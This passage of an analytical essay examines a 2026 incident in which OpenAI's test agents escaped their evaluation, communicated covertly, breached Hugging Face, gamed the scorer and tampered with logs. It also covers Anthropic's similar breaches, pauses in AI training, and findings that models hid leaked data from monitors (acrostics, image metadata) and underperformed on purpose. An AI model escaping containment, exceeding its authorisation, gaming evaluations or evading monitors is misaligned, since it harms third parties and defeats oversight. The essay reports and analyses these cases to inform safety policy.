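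| 4 to 7 July | They overloaded the service until it failed. | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. |
| 8 July | They got back onto the internet and built a new message board. | OpenAI did not notice. |
| 10 to 13 July | They found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face contained the intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July. |
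| 19 and 20 July | They took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. | An alarm led OpenAI to investigate. It stopped the tests and found that the attackers were its own agents. |
| 23 to 29 July | One version of the main model's family kept running. | OpenAI shut down the rest of the family by 23 July and the last version on 29 July. |

### Who knew and who could have stopped it

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble around 26 May, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, 55 days later. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers had seen the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit. This account is a little too kind to OpenAI, because responders had already worked out by 27 June that agents in a test were using the package service as a message board. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response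 didn't know that the board existed or how much the communication mattered, and they treated the incident as a compromised piece of software. Rebuilding the software cleared the message board only as a side effect.

So the company had much of the information it needed, but the people who could have acted on it did not have it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring would not have fixed the failure to act.

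Hugging Face was quicker, disclosing on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that the agent was its own. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its agents had obtained, and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

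OpenAI already used monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. The company believes that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they would probably do less well against something new. Even a warning of more than ten days, which somebody got in June, helps only if the person who gets it stops the run.

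It is less clear whether anyone could have challenged the decision to continue. The technical report describes a judgement that stopping was unnecessary, but it does not describe anyone arguing to stop and being overruled. The old rules were probably unclear, because OpenAI has since promised clearer ones about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

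Some of the best-documented objections came from the agents. One looked at the message board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences. A third hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers until another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes, and it took this message as permission. No person was involved in any of these decisions, so they were not examples of human control.

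Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could stop the agents. It ended the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July and blocked the test from starting again. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. But on 29 July, nine days after the first order to stop, it found another version from the same family running, which shows that a developer can only shut down the copies it knows about. The stop in early July was also quick, but it targeted the package service, and the behaviour returned within about a day of the tests restarting.

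Undoing the effects was harder. Inside OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and began to rebuild the affected cluster. On 19 July, before this clean-up, agents running a different research model, which had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. To reverse what a model has done, a developer therefore has to remove anything it left that other models could use.

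At Hugging Face, the agents had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Scientific American reported that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software, though it was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and repair its machines, which OpenAI could not do for it. Neither company could be sure of erasing every copy of what the agents had read.

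The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, considers control over an autonomous AI system lost once people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" it (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, but only after the damage was done, so it did not have reliable control over them.

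OpenAI did not have de facto control over these agents between 8 and 20 July, because it did not detect or stop them in time. On 27 June it could probably still have ended the test technically, and the failure was institutional. After 8 July the problem was also technical, because the agents were outside their barriers and OpenAI's monitoring had not detected this. The panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, finds failures in isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

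All of this was foreseeable. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an imaginary frontier laboratory. In the exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Such exercises can't prove that a real company will respond badly, but in this case the warning was right.

### What drove the agents

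ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. On the July message board, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible, and the main offenders were the ones that spent the most effort on reasoning.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises an inquiry he carried out with METR. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked for the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

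Some agents had read the public version of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. The agents broke into another company's systems to satisfy that check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, and their scores did not improve.

Training was partly the cause. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. Training then reinforced the cheating. Strengthening barriers during a slowdown after an incident would therefore not remove behavior the model had already learned.

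Habits can depend heavily on circumstances, though. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left these protections and its usual filters out of the original test because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Even that reduction would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. As a very rough guide, if all 1,200 agents had been inclined to attack, a hundredth of them would still be a dozen, and one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the rest.

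### How much outsiders could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's inquiry. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. This excluded the sightings in May, the alarm in June and the response after 19 July, so outsiders could check the agents' conduct much better than the company's.

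Commenters on the forum LessWrong criticised other limits of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. METR noticed that one of the models analysing the transcripts did not say explicitly that an agent had behaved deceptively, and that a second suggested the first might have overstated the problem. METR saw no sign that either was lying.

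The report has some independence, although OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and OpenAI let them come back twice when their first visit proved too short. But most of the evidence about OpenAI's own decisions comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent a missed alarm, but it is less safe to assume that OpenAI missed nothing else.

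### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured and that the first three incidents, the earliest in April, involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model.

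In one respect this is more worrying than the OpenAI case. OpenAI's monitoring eventually raised an alarm that led to the source, whereas Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's accident. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have taken much longer to learn that its models had broken into three organisations.

Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. Somebody reading 100 transcripts a day would take almost a year, on average, to find one, so a developer has to rely on automated searches to detect misconduct. If the fourth incident was already in the transcripts when Anthropic first searched them, that search missed one of the four. The rate also applies only to Anthropic's tests, most of which may have given the models no opportunity for such misconduct.

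Nobody could challenge or stop these agents at the time, because nobody knew what they were doing. The runs presumably ended when the tests did. Undoing the effects came late and depended on the victims. For example, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, which their owners would have had to clean up. Anthropic could have switched off any of these models at any time, so its technical ability to stop them was probably adequate, but it was of no use while the agents' actions went undetected.

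The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. Most of these incidents are probably smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but they make it hard to treat the July attack as an isolated accident at one company.

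### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's first pause was prompted by the Hugging Face incident and by concern that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, as Axios reported. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

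OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. For models like Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. The company also built stronger isolation around risky work and began to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These changes respond directly to what went wrong in July. The monitoring relies on the models' written reasoning remaining readable, which is uncertain.

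OpenAI would start its largest run only after using smaller ones to see how its models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. This resembles staged development, except that OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. The run was still on hold on 26 August. It started on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), so it waited at least ten days after the announcement.

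OpenAI restarted its most ambitious training before all the repairs were complete. In its technical report of 26 August, it said it was still developing a company-wide tool for halting tests and a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alarm. The largest run may have had adequate protection of its own.

### The pauses and the shelved release in September

Anthropic paused some of its training too, as Kahn (2026) noted on 1 September in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August, described a pause of several weeks that covered only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises). Anthropic also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside companies. The incidents it had found in July were presumably the main reason.

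A pause like this is less disruptive than stopping all training, but it works only if the company knows which environments are risky. Anthropic's own incidents happened in misconfigured tests, which a company can easily classify as safe.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead reports that the trigger was earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both may have contributed.

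This pause had no fixed end. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Only people at OpenAI can tell whether the company is confident, and they have an interest in resuming. On 29 September, the company published its guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, which do list things that others can check, such as whether a monitor can pause a run automatically.

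The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do when tested internally. The reported decision covered only the release.

OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November, so the delay to the Astra line was short. OpenAI must also have resumed some of the work it paused in September, unless it didn't count Astra 6.2 among its most capable models. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI had repaired the fault in 6.1 or the newer version never had it. That same month, OpenAI published its new sequence of safety reviews, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, this time without an incident prompting it.

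### Two readings of the pauses

Someone who thinks the pauses worked can point out that developers did stop. OpenAI gave up time on its most valuable work, at what it calls "significant cost", and used that time to repair specific faults. By September, it was better at least at detecting and stopping a problem. It halted the affected run at most five days after the agent got out, whereas in the summer almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. OpenAI also caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model.

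The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because one agent that questions a chatbot is a much smaller problem than hundreds that attack a company. The July agents had also been breaking rules for two months before anyone understood what was happening, and it is hard to rule out that similar agents went unnoticed before the September one. Still, the response was faster, as one would expect if the new monitoring and clearer rules were working.

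Someone who thinks the pauses failed can point out that the agent got out only 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, while again trying to get past an internet restriction during its work. GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably finished training after the summer's repairs, went beyond its authorisation in tests. In July, the agents had built a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. On this reading, each pause led to repairs to the barriers around the models but left the models much as they were, so the next agent found another way out.

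The UN panel's brief supports the second reading more than the first, although it appeared before OpenAI disclosed its second pause. In the panel's view, the immediate lesson of July is that cybersecurity basics were overlooked. A few weeks of repairs might be enough to fix that. The panel is more concerned about how developers train agents, because current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It adds that "this is not only a question of speed", since safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

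Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says three conditions coincided in July: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A developer can fix an environment in two weeks. Changing a model's goals takes longer, because the developer has to change its training and then find out whether the change holds in situations the training did not cover. Capability barely falls during a pause unless the developer withdraws the model.

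The second reading seems more accurate about the models, and the first about the companies. The pauses probably made it easier to detect and stop agents that exceeded their limits. There is much less evidence that they made agents more inclined to stay within those limits, although OpenAI had begun to work on that as well.

A second incident is weak evidence that the repairs failed, however, because a company that looks harder will find more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents got out 20 times a month before the repairs and the company noticed a tenth of the cases. After the repairs they get out 5 times a month, and it notices four fifths. Known incidents have doubled from 2 to 4, although the real number has fallen by three quarters. Without an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss, the count of known incidents can be misleading about whether the repairs worked.

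### The missing comparison

The effect of the August pause is hard to isolate because no other company had the same incident with the same model, made the same repairs and kept training. Along with pausing, OpenAI reassigned people, extended its monitoring, revised its alignment training and moved on to a different model. If control improved, the extended monitoring might explain all of the improvement, and OpenAI could have extended it without pausing.

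In early July, OpenAI stopped for about two days and made narrow repairs, and the behaviour returned within a day of the restart. In August, it paused for two weeks and made broad repairs, and the next known escape in training came 23 days after the restart. These results can't be used to predict how long a two-month pause would prevent escapes, because the models, tasks and monitors all differed, and two cases would be too few even if they hadn't.

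Comparing companies is no easier. A company with no reported incidents may have better control, or it may never have searched its transcripts. Anthropic seemed to have no reported incidents until July. According to the panel's web page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

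Developers could answer part of the question themselves by running a saved version of a model on the same tasks with and without a given safeguard. OpenAI did this when it added its customer instructions and saw attacks fall a hundredfold. Such an experiment measures the safeguard's effect but doesn't show whether the company had to stop training to build it. It also requires access to the model that misbehaved. OpenAI had encrypted that model and withdrawn it from its own researchers, which was sensible containment but made the most informative experiments impossible.

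To show whether pausing training speeds up control work, a company could publish how many safeguards it finished and how many staged escapes its monitors caught in the month before a pause, during the pause, and in the month after. If the work went no faster during the pause, the pause would only have delayed the next model. Work that went twice as fast would be the first direct evidence that slowing down helps developers establish control.

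## The objection that control falls behind capability even at a slower pace

Even if control work went twice as fast during a pause, it might not keep up, because each new model may need more of it than the last. Control lag is how far de facto control trails what the current models require. One can measure it in months of unfinished work, or as the capability gap between the strongest model a developer is running and the strongest it could control.

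Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and preparing for the next doubling takes *w* months of control work. Control's lag behind capability shrinks when *d* is larger than *w* and grows when *d* is smaller. Slowing down makes *d* larger, but the objection is that *w* also grows as models improve, so a pace that is slow enough today will be too fast later. The earlier example left out this growth because it fixed control work at 24 months.

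### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers rely heavily on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote there, even when they had information about the monitor, and thought this ability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. That finding was out of date six months later. According to Forkast, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score is bad for monitoring because a model with this ability can leave evidence of misbehavior out of its written reasoning.

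OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes further tests in which a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did during a task. For example, testers slip a hint into a question for Astra and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

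The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the chain of thought, mostly because Astra writes less there, and sometimes almost nothing. It also did worse on Astra when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, but part of that gain came from Astra being clumsier at hiding what it did. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less intent on hiding the figures.

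Astra can also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may now be about ten times longer. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. It could not hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so for now it can probably evade monitors only on tasks that need little written reasoning, although the range of such tasks has just grown considerably.

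The worst of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Without that instruction, Astra seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI relied on findings like this in deciding to release it. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in about half of Apollo's samples that it was being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. A model that writes less may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the reassurance from these results depends partly on how much of the model's reasoning is visible, and that has declined.

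Pachocki gives three causes for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges during training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone. They want to leave it alone because a model that training punishes for bad thoughts may learn to hide them.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
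- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

A fourth possible cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that keeps some of its reasoning steps out of natural language. Pachocki and several colleagues said that earlier coverage had caused undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause the change in how well Astra controls its chain of thought, but outsiders can't check this. The cause matters because a developer can drop a design, but can hardly make a model more capable without also improving what it can do when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

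Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact will make reasoning easier to monitor again. He would also combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity. OpenAI concedes that there is "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will be enough. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as saying that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

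Supporters of slower development can reasonably reply that monitoring weakened because OpenAI built a more capable model, and would not have weakened if the company had spent those months studying the old one. Slower growth in capability should therefore also slow the loss of monitoring and leave more time to find a substitute. The findings instead weaken the case for a slowdown that lasts a set time regardless of what happens to monitoring. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises, but its system card doesn't define that limit. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, wants companies to agree on shared bounds so that none of them gains by building models that are harder to read.

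### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now does a lot of the work of improving AI, so the need for control could grow faster than anyone planned. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. Such rates depend a lot on which models are compared. Anthropic's best models of March 2024, 2025 and 2026 imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Based on these three models alone, growth slowed in the second year but stayed well ahead of the earlier trend.

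Anthropic also asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that these speedups don't measure how much faster real training gets, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

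Claude's judgement about what to research is weaker. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about a fifth of the time.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July. Claude then studied how each kind of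 task is done, and a separate Claude rated how automated it was. An independent rater would be better, but a moderate error in the ratings would hardly explain so large a rise.

AI can speed up research a great deal without setting off growth that feeds itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any more people or chips if

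*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when existing algorithms are 1% better. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. *b* is the percentage by which improvements speed up when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms are 1% better. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum *a* + *bc* is 0.8, and growth fades unless developers keep adding people and chips. If *b* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates by itself.

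Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale. They estimate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, and that it has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% multiply it by 4. This gap is considerable, but it seems to be closing. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate.

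Bottlenecks could keep it from closing entirely. If AI writes code faster than people can review it, or produces more ideas than the available chips can test, *b* falls. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. But two METR economists (2026) call their calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

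This mildly supports the case for slowing down. While the sum is below 1, acceleration requires more people and chips, which a company or government can ration. If the sum were above 1, rationing their growth would no longer prevent acceleration, and a slowdown would have to interrupt the loop itself, as Amodei's waiting period is supposed to do.

Control research can use the same AI help, but the benefit depends largely on how much of that help companies assign to it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

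### Time to build and time to check

People have to check some of what AI builds, and they don't get faster when the models do. About 30,000 agents worked on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, mostly by other software. People saw around 50 of those.

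Outside testers face tighter limits on time and access. Apollo's evaluation of Astra lasted three days, and Apollo could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review specified in advance. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They avoid the term "time to understand" because understanding a model may have no end.

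Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company builds a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each of them. The team finishes reviewing the first model two months after the second is ready, finishes reviewing the second four months after the third is ready, and falls two months further behind with each model. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still finish two months after the next model was ready. To close that gap, the company would have to shorten the review or delay the next model, because hiring alone can't do it.

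Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason in principle why checking must take less time than building. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one. They want each developer to announce in advance what a review must complete before the next step begins. A developer could publish this rule and its building and checking times without slowing down, so the rule would constrain it only if somebody could enforce it.

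Both numbers would be easy to manipulate. A company could say that building began later than it did, or specify a review so narrow that it always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an outside supervisor measure both times. They also acknowledge that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent, so the times alone are weak evidence of safety. The times would be most useful as a trend. If building time fell from six months to three over two years while checking time stayed at five, outsiders would know that the company was accumulating review debt or doing less thorough reviews.

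AI can speed up the checking. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain. But the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs, even though they were ordinary ones that nobody had tried to hide.

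### Progress that builds up during a pause

Slowing down might also delay control research and make a sudden jump in capability more likely when the limits came off, as the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories achieved very little. She argued that a pause would bring back that "winter". Her critics replied that nobody wanted to pause and then lift every limit, because the pause was supposed to make time for lasting regulation. Belrose doubted that such regulation would ever come, in which case the limits would come off anyway.

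She was partly right, since a pause in 2023 would have delayed work on monitoring models' written reasoning. The argument is weaker in 2026 because researchers can use capable models to do safety research. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Still, with models that can do this, the field is unlikely to stagnate as it did before 2020.

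The worry about a jump after a pause is, if anything, more serious now because there are more chips to stockpile. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. Taken literally, that means capacity would more than quadruple during a 12-month pause. Algorithms are also improving. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. If both trends continued during the pause, developers could restart with around ten times the effective computing power.

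Algorithmic progress and chip purchases would probably both slow during a pause. Pachocki observes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go along with access to computing power, and a pause would presumably end the largest experiments. Companies might also order fewer chips if they could not train on them, though they would still need plenty to serve customers. Turning ten times the computing power into a finished model would also take time. Stored chips are useful for control work too, as OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use at what it calls "significant compute cost".

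Any limit that holds capability below what the available chips allow creates the risk of a sudden jump when the limit ends or somebody breaks it. People sometimes cite this risk as a reason to prefer a steady slower pace to a pause, but it applies to both. A developer could reduce it by restarting with a modest training run, testing the result, and only then using more of its chips.

### Whether success carries over to stronger models

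Developers could finish all the control work that today's models need and still be unprepared for the next ones. MIRI quotes two leading OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023 that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" because they depend on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise AI that is much smarter than they are. MIRI adds that models have learned to recognise tests and behave innocently in them, which it regards as a growing threat to anyone's ability to evaluate them.

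The 2023 statement is about superintelligence, and much of today's control might well carry over to the next model or two. AISI's tests of Astra show how hard it is to tell whether it will. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets on the internet that were outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the testers simply stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 in 500. But Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, sometimes because it had noticed inaccuracies in it, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacked only because it believed that nothing was real, the 60 runs overstate the danger, unless it would also mistake a real network for a simulation, as other companies' models have done.

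Some kinds of control should work better than others as models become more capable. Getting better at mathematics doesn't give a model without an internet connection access to the internet, though it may find a connection that its developers overlooked. A developer can use an off switch in the data centre without understanding the model, but knowing when to use it requires reading the model's reasoning and trusting its test results, both of which depend on understanding the model.

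Small steps help because developers can test their control methods at each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods that work on one generation have a 95% chance of still working on the next. Without further testing, the chance that they all still work is about 77% after five generations and about 60% after ten. Testing at every generation changes those figures, provided that the tests still reveal failures, but spreading the ten generations over twice as many years does not. If models learn to recognize the tests and behave well only during them, the developer will keep getting good results and will have no reason to stop.

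Anthropic describes a worse possibility, in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming "more frequent but less understood". The chance of success would then fall with each generation, so early results would look better than later ones.

### An example in which the work keeps growing

Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months if nobody slows down. The first doubling needs 5 months of control work, and each later doubling needs 25% more than the one before. The numbers are invented, and a 25% increase per doubling is meant to stand for weaker monitoring, longer checks and results that don't carry over. The second doubling then needs 6.25 months and the third about 7.8. The total after *n* doublings is

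20 × (1.25ⁿ − 1) months

When development runs at full speed, control falls behind capability from the start, because the control work takes 5 months and only 4 are available. The table compares two ways of slowing down.

| Doubling | Total control work needed (months) | Months available with 8-month doublings | Months available with a 12-month pause, then 4-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.0 | 8 | 16 |
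| 2nd | 11.3 | 16 | 20 |
| 3rd | 19.1 | 24 | 24 |
| 4th | 28.8 | 32 | 28 |
| 5th | 41.0 | 40 | 32 |

If capability doubles every 8 months, control falls behind at the fifth doubling, when developers need 41 months of work and have had 40. With the pause, control falls behind at the fourth doubling, when they need 28.8 months and have had 28. The pause gives developers a large head start, but they lose it quickly because capability then returns to its old speed, and by the fifth doubling they are 9 months behind. If progress also builds up during the pause, so that the first two doublings afterwards take only 2 months each, the fourth doubling arrives in month 24, almost 5 months before control is ready for it.

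Slowing to one doubling every 8 months only delays the point at which control falls behind capability. Control's margin is largest after the third doubling and then shrinks, because the fourth requires nearly 10 months of control work. With 12-month doublings, control keeps up until the eighth. At any constant pace, control eventually falls behind. For control to keep up, developers would have to make each doubling take 25% longer than the last, and ten doublings would take almost 14 years instead of 40 months.

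These results depend heavily on the assumption that control work grows by 25% per doubling. At 10%, 8-month doublings would be slow enough for control to keep up until the eleventh, more than seven years away. If AI took over so much of the control work that each doubling needed less than the last, a constant pace could be slow enough indefinitely. Nobody has measured this growth rate, and publishing how long each model took to check would be a start.

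### What kind of slowing each assumption favours

| If this is true | Developers would do best to |
|---|---|
| Each doubling needs the same amount of control work | Slow to a steady pace at which every doubling takes longer than its control work |
| Each doubling needs more than the last | Begin each step only when control for it is ready, so that the waits grow with the work |
| Monitoring weakens as models improve | Stop at an agreed minimum of monitorability |
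| AI research starts to accelerate by itself | Restrict the use of new models in AI research, because rationing chips will not be enough |
| Checking takes longer than building | Hold each model back until the review of the last one is complete |
| Control research needs better models | Take small steps, and let control researchers use each new model first |
| Progress builds up behind a limit | Lift the limit gradually |
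| Success does not carry over | Repeat the tests at every step, and stop if models see through them |

A pause of fixed length is not the best response to any of these. It suits a backlog that does not grow, such as a list of known faults in the barriers around a model. Most of the other rows favour some version of staged development, in which the length of the wait depends on what developers find, so nobody can say in advance how long the slowdown would last. The objection is therefore a strong argument against the milder proposals of 2026 but a fairly weak one against slowing down as such.

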